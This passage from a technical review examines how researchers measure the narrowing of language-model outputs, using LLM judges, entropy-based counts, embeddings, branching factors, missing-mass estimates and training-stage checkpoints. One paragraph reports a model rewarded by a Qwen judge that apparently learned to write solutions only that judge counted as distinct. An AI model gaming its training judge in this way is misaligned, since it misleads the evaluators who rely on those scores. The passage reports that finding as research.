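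Many recent studies instead ask a large language model to act as the judge. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) reports its judge's errors in each direction, which makes a correction possible. On 50 pairs that people had labelled as different approaches, the judge recognised 41. On 50 pairs with the same approach, it wrongly called 13 different. In the four-approach example, the chance that two random solutions differ in approach falls from 0.70 in the base model to 0.26 after the reward step. A judge with these error rates would report 0.65 and 0.41, so it would miss almost half of the fall. If d is the reported share of different pairs, the corrected share is

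(d − 0.26) / (0.82 − 0.26),

where 0.26 is the judge's rate of false differences and 0.82 its rate of correctly recognised ones. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on both models. It may not be, since a trained model's solutions could be neater and easier to compare.

A judge can't be much more reliable than the definition it applies. The people in Lee and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 64 of the 80 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16. Their judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85 percent of all pairs and differed on only two of the 64 that people had agreed on. This implies about ten errors among the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than chance. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups factual claims rather than solutions, found a similar limit, with a correlation of only 0.44 between two people's ratings of how well the claims in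 a group belonged together.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may match the vertex formula with completing the square, and completing the square with a solution that shifts the curve sideways, but not match the vertex formula with the shift. The number of groups then depends on how the program resolves the conflict. Asking the judge to sort all the solutions at once avoids these contradictions, but the judge has to handle more text at a time.

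The judge used to evaluate a model should not be one that helped train it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that one judge, a Qwen model, classed as different from the rest. The number of approaches fell by 18 percent during training when counted by that judge, but by 38 percent when counted by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the training judge classed as different.

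### From groups to a measure of breadth

Once the answers are in groups, the shares of the groups give an entropy:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i).

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the effective number of options. Ecologists use the same quantity for species, as *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) explains. Four equally common approaches have an effective number of 4, and a model that always uses one approach has an effective number of 1. For the base model's shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, H is 1.28 and the effective number is 3.60. After the reward step, H is 0.53 and the effective number is 1.71.

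Another simple measure is the number of distinct options in k answers. *NoveltyBench* uses k = 10. If you know each option's probability p(i), the expected count is the sum of 1 − (1 − p(i))ᵏ over all options.

| Measure | Base model | After the reward step |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of approaches | 3.60 | 1.71 |
| Chance that two answers differ in approach | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Expected distinct approaches in 10 answers | 3.51 | 2.08 |
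| Expected distinct approaches in 1,000 answers | 4.00 | 3.98 |

All four rows describe the same change in probabilities. The model seems to have lost more than a third of its approaches in a sample of ten answers, but almost none in a sample of a thousand. The small sample is closer to what a user experiences, while the large one shows that the approaches still exist. A count of distinct approaches therefore means little without k, the number of answers sampled.

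An effective number estimated from observed shares also depends on the sample size. Twenty answers from the base model would give about 3.3 on average, rather than 3.60, because a small sample tends to miss rare options and look more uneven than the model is. The bias shrinks as the sample grows. Comparing two models at the same sample size reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because it also depends on how many rare options each model has.

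None of these measures accounts for quality. In *NoveltyBench*, which tested models from 2024, Llama 3.2 1B gave an average of 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.20. The benchmark also has a utility score that does account for quality. It gives no credit for repeats and less credit to later answers, assuming that a user has an 80 percent chance of asking for another answer each time. The larger model scored higher, 3.39 to 2.81, so many of the small model's extra options were apparently not worth having. For reasoning problems, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but a model can have a high pass@k with only one approach.

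### Measures that skip the grouping

Embeddings let researchers measure breadth without sorting answers into groups. The usual measure is the mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of two answers, averaged over all pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure takes little compute and needs no threshold for deciding when two answers are the same, but it can't go above 1 when similarities aren't negative, so it responds less and less as options are added. For equally common and completely dissimilar options, the average over independent draws is 0.50 with two options, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight, while the effective number of options doubles at each step.

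Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score is an effective number that takes the similarity between answers into account. For n answers, they put the similarity of every pair into an n-by-n table, K, and compute the eigenvalues of K/n, which describe how much independent variation the table contains. These eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the entropy formula, and the score is again the exponential of the entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At a similarity of 0.9 they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.22. It would be 2 for completely dissimilar answers and 1 for identical ones.

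If answers in the same group have a similarity of 1 and answers in different groups have a similarity of 0, the Vendi Score equals the effective number of groups. With ordinary embeddings it can be much lower, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas. At exactly 0.7, two answers with different ideas would score 1.53 and four would score 2.18. A researcher who treated these scores as counts of ideas would greatly underestimate how many the model has.

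In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures on collections of 10,000 items. They controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how different the categories were. Several measures outperformed mean pairwise distance on all three tests. Graph Entropy, which links the items into a network and measures the network's structure, did best overall. Differences between categories were the hardest to detect. The collections were much larger than the few dozen answers in a typical model study, so the ranking may not hold for small samples.

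Lee and colleagues found that automatic distance measures were good at telling a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but much less reliable at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. An embedding score may therefore be enough to detect nearly complete collapse, but it's weak evidence about whether a model has lost one of several approaches.

### Counting the next steps

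Access to a model's token probabilities allows a different kind of measurement. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. If H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

B = exp(H / N).

B is the number of equally likely branches at each step that would give a tree of N steps the same total entropy as the model. The researchers estimated B from 50 outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy at each token from the model's probabilities. For long outputs, they used the average of −log p over the tokens the model chose, which takes less compute and approaches the same value as outputs get longer.

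In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the branching factor was about two to five times lower after instruction tuning and preference tuning than in the base models. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where the factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. The factor also fell as base models wrote, since each new token restricts what can sensibly follow. Someone who compares a short answer from one model with a long answer from another could therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of training. Yang and colleagues checked how the factor changed with position before comparing models.

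The branching factor can be almost unaffected by how varied a model's approaches are. Suppose every solution to the quadratic problem is 100 tokens long and the approach determines every word. The branching factor is then 1.013 for the base model and 1.005 after the reward step, because the single choice of approach is averaged over 100 tokens. Conversely, a branching factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to about 83 million equally likely texts, but all of them could use the same approach, such as completing the square. The branching factor is useful for studying how predictable a model's text is and why changing the decoding settings has little effect on tuned models, but it can't replace a count of approaches.

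### Options that never appear

After the reward step, symmetry has a probability of 0.004, so it would appear at least once in 16 answers about 6 percent of the time, and in 1,000 answers about 98 percent of the time. Researchers who sampled 16 answers per prompt would nearly always conclude that the approach was missing.

If an option never appears in n answers, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. This limit comes from setting the chance of missing an option of probability p in all n answers, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solving for p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 0.003 for 1,000 answers and about 0.15 for 20. It applies only to an option that the researcher named in advance.

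A researcher may also want to know how much probability belongs to options that nobody thought to name. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next answer will be a new option as the share of answers whose option appears exactly once in the sample. This works because, if one answer is set aside, its option is missing from the rest only when it appears once in the full sample. The method assumes nothing about how the probabilities are distributed, but the answers must be independent.

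Small samples make the estimate very rough. Twenty answers from the model after the reward step might contain 17 solutions by completing the square, two by calculus and one by the vertex formula. One answer in 20 is a singleton, so the estimate is 0.05, while the true probability of the only unseen approach is 0.004. If the other three answers had all used calculus, the estimate would be zero, while the two unseen approaches would have a combined probability of 0.062.

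*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for any distribution: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N),

where N is the number of answers. At 95 percent confidence this comes to about 0.16 for 1,000 answers and 0.05 for 10,000. For 20 answers it is greater than 1, which rules out nothing. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but an estimate from a few dozen answers can't support a precise claim about what remains unseen.

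The estimate also depends on what the researcher counts. If all 20 answers have different wording and the researcher counts exact texts, every answer is a singleton and the estimate is 1. That is close to correct for texts, since the next answer will almost certainly have new wording, but it doesn't measure how likely the next answer is to take a new approach. A judge that wrongly splits groups also raises the estimate, because it creates false singletons. Neither Good–Turing nor the 3/n limit shows whether an unseen option is any good.

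### A reference and a margin of error

An effective number of 1.71 can be judged low or high only by comparison. For measuring how much a training stage narrows the options, the best reference is usually the checkpoint from before that stage, sampled with the same prompts and settings. Base models complicate this because they may not answer a plain question and often need a few worked examples in the prompt. Those examples can narrow the base model's answers or steer them towards a particular approach, so the comparison is inexact if the later checkpoint answers without them.

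Human answers can serve as a reference for judging whether a model is too narrow. Eight of the *NoveltyBench* researchers answered the benchmark's 100 hand-written prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so they treat the variety in their answers as a rough lower bound on the variety among people in general. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

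Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticized the earlier study for using too low a baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and compared it with pairs of answers to different prompts, whose median similarity was about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas, compared with about 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs in the earlier study. Some convergence therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much of what looked like sameness of ideas came from answering the same question.

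The margin of error should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of answers. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise result for that prompt but very little information about others. A common way to account for this is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes the result, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval. When two models are compared, each draw should use the same prompts for both, so that an unusually open-ended prompt counts equally in both results. The interval covers only the two saved models, so it doesn't show whether a second training run with a different random seed would have lost the same options.

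### When the measures disagree

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They also asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and no significant correlation with the ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61, though the difference is only suggestive with 90 pairs. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

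To compare measures with different units, the researchers calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra),

where D_inter is the average distance between answers from different models to the same prompt, D_intra is the distance between answers from the same model, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random across prompts and models. N is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random one. By embedding similarity, N was 0.905, which makes the models look nearly interchangeable. By BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, it was 0.341, and by the way answers ended it was only 0.101. The models mostly conveyed similar content in different words and with different habits of presentation.

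The choice of measure also affected whether models appeared to become more alike over time. Across five families of open models, the embedding distance between models fell by 10 percent from 2024 to 2026, but the distance based on matching sentences rose by 9.6 percent. Over the same period, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Model sizes and designs also changed between years, so these trends don't isolate an effect of training.

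Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar difference between measures within one task. An instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective number of directions in the embeddings from 44 to 120, averaged over twelve topics. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The instruction also led to more answers that couldn't be classified, so it may have produced new ideas that the labels missed, or only new phrasing.

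The same measure can give different results on the same answers, depending on how responses that list several options are counted. In one set of 750 metaphors for time, counting every metaphor the models mentioned, including each one in a list, gave an effective number of comparisons of 6.23. Counting only the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor gave 1.86, and 85 percent of those responses used a river.

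## How finished AI assistants compare with people, web search and one another

Outside researchers can usually query only the finished version of a commercial assistant, because its developer keeps the earlier checkpoints private. They can count the assistant's options but can't compare that count with one from before training, so they compare the assistant with people, web search results or other assistants.

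Suppose an assistant completes the square in 19 of 20 solutions to the quadratic problem. If the pupils in a class use all four approaches between them, the assistant is narrower than the class. If a web search finds explanations of three approaches, someone who asks the assistant instead will probably miss two of them. If other companies' assistants also nearly always complete the square, asking several of them won't help much in finding other approaches. But none of these findings would show that training narrowed the assistant's range, because its base model may have favoured the same approach just as strongly.

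### Different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling at 0.9. They averaged the embedding similarity between answers to the same request. When all the answers came from one model, the average was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between two different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, averaged 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

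The upper end of that range is better evidence of convergence than the lower end, because even answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.7.

For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. The models' answers therefore overlap, but the models are far from interchangeable.

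The study's two clusters of time metaphors, rivers and weavers, appeared in a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the differences between embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar plots for 15 newer models, the two dimensions captured 25 to 41 percent of the variation. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, in the original study's wider collection. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of these answers, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. With one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than two main groups would be. Jiang and colleagues now describe the clusters more cautiously, as "two visually prominent regions".

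### People

AI assistants may choose the river so often because people favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the comparison back to Heraclitus, but neither study includes human answers to the same request, so they can't show whether this is the reason.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison, they used seven models from seven developers so that closely related models wouldn't make the group look uniform. They measured the embedding distance between each pair of participants' answers. A journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), appeared in *PNAS Nexus*.

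| Test | Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | list creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | list ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models gave much more similar answers than the people did on all three tests. Individually, they did about as well as people, with slightly higher originality scores on the first and third tests and lower ones on the second. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of creativity research, also reports that models beat the average person in most comparisons of this kind. Models can score well individually and still give similar answers, because each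 score doesn't depend on what other participants say. For example, seven models could all suggest the same original use for a fork, and each could get a high score for it.

Some of the gap comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for the objects, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size. The study's very small p-values also overstate the evidence, since seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. Still, the gaps are large, and the second and third tests allow little variation in the form of the answers.

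The researchers also changed the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. The default was "You are a helpful assistant." Telling the models to give bold, original answers and promising $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. But telling them to give bland, generic answers also raised it, to 0.492. Part of the increase may therefore come from changing the default prompt at all. Results under a default prompt don't show how varied the models can be.

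One-word answers avoid most questions about style and embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick any word. Most models received each request eight times, always in a new conversation. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer 95 percent of those for tools. When the models could pick any word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". When the prompt no longer asked for a single word, oak still made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

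For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with records of the examples people give. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20, and they left out answers that people tend to give second, such as orange and tomato. Even the models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were mustard. A user who asks for a tree and gets "oak" loses little, so the census is better evidence of shared defaults than of harm to users.

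### Web search

On factual topics, AI answers can be compared with what a reader could find online. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a team led by Dustin Wright at the University of Copenhagen asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each. The researchers used a language model to split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program to group claims that implied each other. They then reduced the models' samples so that each covered about the same share of the claims its model was likely to make, and calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

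The models were compared with up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. Search averaged an effective 3,110 claims per topic, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, about 16 percent fewer. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7 percent, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The true gap may be larger, because the search sample was often too small to cover as large a share of the available claims as the models' samples did.

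GPT-5 was also unusually varied. Based on a statistical model fitted to all the results, the estimate for a typical assistant is about 940 claims when it answers from memory and about 1,600 when it can use retrieved web pages. Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves more, but they didn't test this. Some of the smaller models' extra variety could also be error, since the count includes false claims.

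Forty web pages usually have many authors with different purposes, while one model answers all 200 wordings, so its answers would be expected to contain fewer distinct claims. The comparison makes sense for a whole population. If many people ask the same assistant about the Falklands War, they will together see fewer distinct claims than if they had read widely among the search results. But the comparison doesn't show that one person learns less from one answer than from the one or two pages they would otherwise have read.

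The missing claims also weren't spread evenly. For country-specific topics, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local version significantly more for none. The researchers asked the questions in English, so the result may not hold for someone who asks in Korean or Portuguese.

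### Changes over time and models from 2026

How much broader newer models appear depends on the measure. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, the variety of claims rose over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers applied the hivemind study's average-similarity measure to the same answers. That measure relies on embeddings, which can miss differences between claims. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. The claim count is therefore the better guide to changes in factual variety, but the newest model it covers dates from August 2025.

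Results for 2026 models mostly concern creative or arbitrary choices. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The similarity between answers from the same model, averaged over all the models and twelve metaphor topics, was 0.805, in line with the earlier hivemind result. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison can't rule out a small change, but it gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

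Parikh's census extends to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. He scores each model by how surprising its answers are compared with the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is roughly an answer's share among the other models' answers, so each extra point, or bit, means that the model's answers are half as common elsewhere. The score fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, it fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Across the six largest model families, newer releases tended to be slightly more conventional, but the trend disappeared after adjusting for whether each model was a small, cheap version or a flagship.

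A high score doesn't mean that a model's own answers are varied. Claude Fable 5 scored well above Claude Sonnet 5 partly because it named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. Someone who uses only Fable 5 would keep getting the same answers to these questions, although adding it to several other assistants would increase the variety.

### Why different companies' models answer alike

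*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists three reasons companies could arrive at similar models: overlapping web text, the shared objective of predicting the next token, and similar fine-tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues add that developers may train on text generated by other models. Comparing finished models can't distinguish these causes, because each would make the models' answers similar.

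Such comparisons can at least test simple versions of an explanation, such as the idea that models just repeat common words. If they did, their favourite answers would be the most frequent ones in ordinary text. Parikh calculated that choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would produce the favourite only 12 percent of the time on average, while the models produced it 63 percent of the time. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the models' 828 vegetable answers. This rules out word frequency as the main cause, but not pretraining, because a word can be rare overall and still be common in lists of examples.

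The census also suggests that fine-tuning plays a role. Models tuned by hobbyists or small companies, often to play a persona, averaged 2.50 bits, against 1.54 for models from the leading US companies. Under greedy decoding, most of the unusual models moved back towards the common answers, so their most likely answers were often the same as other models' but were given less consistently. That would fit with heavier fine-tuning strengthening existing preferences. But the models in these groups also differ in size, age and training data, any of which could produce the same pattern.

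Reward models are another possible cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings of answers and pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each one. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human ratings on answers that people considered about equally good. Small score differences between equally good answers would matter because training with a weak KL penalty amplifies them. However, correlations usually fall when a researcher selects answers with similar ratings, because there is less variation to predict. The lower agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that reward models are worse at judging these answers.

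## How to trace a loss of options to a training stage and its data

To find out which stage of training narrowed a model, a researcher needs checkpoints from every stage, which a few developers publish. The researcher samples each checkpoint with the same prompts and settings, then attributes any change in breadth between consecutive checkpoints to the stage between them.

Earlier studies mostly looked at one training method at a time, and they attributed the loss of options to different methods. An early example is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), that study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference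 to variety in instruction following. Later studies attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reasoning tasks and to direct preference optimization (DPO) for stories. The studies also used different models, data and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras applied the checkpoint method in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026). They compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model that the others were trained from. They used 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values, usually with 500 prompts each. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, removed any written reasoning, and measured the mean pairwise embedding distance between the final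 answers.

The reasoning line of models was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR. The instruction line went through the same kinds of stages with different data. Six more models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The table shows each change as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

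| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, illustrates the calculation. The distance was 0.172 for the base model. In the instruction line, it fell to 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO and fell to 0.078 after reinforcement learning. Dividing each change by 0.172 gives −39, +21 and −37 percent. DPO broadened the model's answers on this task, although it narrowed them on average. Reinforcement learning removed more than a third of the base model's breadth in the instruction line, but the same method removed almost none in the reasoning line, which had only 30 percent left before that stage.

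A stage can remove only what earlier stages left, so it also helps to measure each loss as a share of what the stage started with. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining distance in the reasoning line and more than a third in the instruction line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that after the reasoning line's SFT the preferred and rejected responses were both close to the model's usual answer, so DPO had little difference between them to increase.

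The instruction line's 38 percent loss at SFT is also misleading because its SFT stage started from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The reasoning checkpoint had 38 percent of the base model's distance and the instruction checkpoint had 62 percent, so the instruction line's SFT stage restored 24 percentage points. Breadth rose on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell on IFEval and WildBench. A researcher who compares each checkpoint with its actual parent would conclude that the first SFT stage greatly narrowed the model and the second partly broadened it again.

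The result also depends on measuring meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the reasoning line's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting only word sequences would have suggested that post-training made the stories more varied. A judge model preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's in 97 percent of comparisons, so the training that makes a collection of stories more alike may still benefit readers who want one good story.

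### Removed errors and lost alternatives

Some of the lost breadth consists of wrong answers. In the earlier problem, the base model gives probability 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, which are both correct, and 0.4 to C, which is wrong. Two randomly sampled answers differ with probability 0.58. Suppose training removes C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged, so that their probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. Two answers now differ with probability 0.28. Two correct answers already differed with probability 0.28 before training, so the whole loss comes from removing the wrong answer.

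Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the distance among all of a model's answers, Dₐ, and the distance among its correct ones, D꜀. The share of the loss that represents real narrowing is then

(D꜀ of the base model − D꜀ of the trained model) / (Dₐ of the base model − Dₐ of the trained model).

The next table applies the formula to the study's figures for the finished instruction model. IFEval tests whether a response meets checkable requirements, such as a specified format. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems. The last column gives the shares that the researchers report in their text.

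| Task | All answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Real narrowing, calculated | Real narrowing, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146, 0.057 | 0.119, 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.078 | 0.135, 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198, 0.101 | 0.145, 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
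| HumanEval | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

Most of the figures roughly agree, but those for MBPP do not. The calculated share due to removed errors is 38 percent, so the text may have swapped it with the share due to real narrowing. A separate comparison of correct programs' syntax trees, which represent code structure regardless of layout, supports the higher figure for real narrowing. On MBPP, the average difference between trees fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the instruction model and 0.59 in the reasoning model. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in the base model and hardly changed in the instruction model.

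The HumanEval share is the least certain. The base model solved few of these problems, and the study lists its success rate as 1.6 percent in one table and 18 percent in another. Measuring the distance among correct answers also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model's figure therefore covers only the problems that were easiest for it, which may have fewer good solutions, while the trained model's figure covers nearly all the problems. Comparing the models only on prompts where each has at least two correct answers would remove this bias.

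Filtering by quality can reverse the comparison. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more variety than other models once only high-quality outputs count. For stories or questions about values, though, no program can sort the correct answers from the rest. One of the reasoning line's largest losses was on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, where it kept only 22 percent of the base model's distance. We can't tell from embeddings whether any viewpoints were lost, or which ones.

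### Written reasoning and majority voting

The reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this format might limit variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered at once. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 points, but the distance between final answers barely changed (0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it). On HumanEval, accuracy fell by 32 points and the answers became more alike. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and that suppressing written reasoning doesn't restore breadth.

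Their figures for summaries don't fit this conclusion. On a set of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summaries only 12.5 percent of the time, down from 38 percent, so part of the extra variety is probably error. The test covers only final answers, and a reasoning model may still try several approaches in its working and then write up the same one every time.

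Lost breadth can make repeated sampling less useful. In majority voting, a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. With 16 answers, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 percent, but added only 0.4 points to the reasoning model's 93 percent. Much of that difference arises because voting had little room to improve the reasoning model's score, since the model found a correct answer in at least one of 16 attempts on only about 95 percent of problems.

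A comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On MATH-Algebra, the reasoning model without its reasoning and a model trained only by reinforcement learning on mathematics both got about 49 percent right on the first attempt. Voting added 7 points for the first model and 15 for the second, whose correct solutions were about twice as far apart. At a given accuracy, the gain from voting depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the correct answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote over 16 samples is usually right. If one wrong answer has all the remaining 0.6, the vote is right only about a fifth of the time. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the second model's larger gain to the variety among its correct solutions, but that can't be the direct cause, because correct solutions all count toward the same final answer. The variety may instead accompany more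 scattered errors.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting cut the finished reasoning model's accuracy from 8.6 to 6.9 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to narrowing, which they say makes the model confident in the misconception, so that voting amplifies the mistake. But voting also cut the base model's accuracy, from 10.0 to 8.6 percent, and made almost no difference to the instruction model. Narrowing can't be necessary for the effect, because a misconception that is already a broad model's most common answer will also win the vote.

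### Whether the data caused the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the narrowing, because the same sequence of methods gave different results in the two lines. The comparison shows that narrowing varies with the data, but the lines differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The reasoning line's SFT data came from two teachers and contained long worked solutions. The instruction line's data came from more sources, including several GPT models, left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. The two lines also started from different checkpoints. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain why one SFT stage narrowed the model and the other broadened it.

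A cleaner experiment would start from one checkpoint and use the same prompts and the same number of examples, varying only whether the responses came from one teacher or several. To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, a researcher could run DPO on a set of response pairs, then run SFT from the same starting checkpoint on just the preferred responses from those pairs. Doing this with both a narrow and a broad set of responses would show how much the data matter, how much the method matters, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds.

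The 93 percent retained under reinforcement learning alone is also weaker evidence than it looks. Those models got between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems right, compared with 56 percent for the base model, and training that barely changed what the models could do would probably leave their variety unchanged too. One coding variant improved much more, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent success on the first attempt at HumanEval problems. The distance among all its answers was slightly greater than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the distance among its correct answers was smaller (0.071 against 0.123). The second comparison is uncertain because the base model gave few correct answers, but it suggests that a high figure for total breadth can hide narrowing among correct answers.

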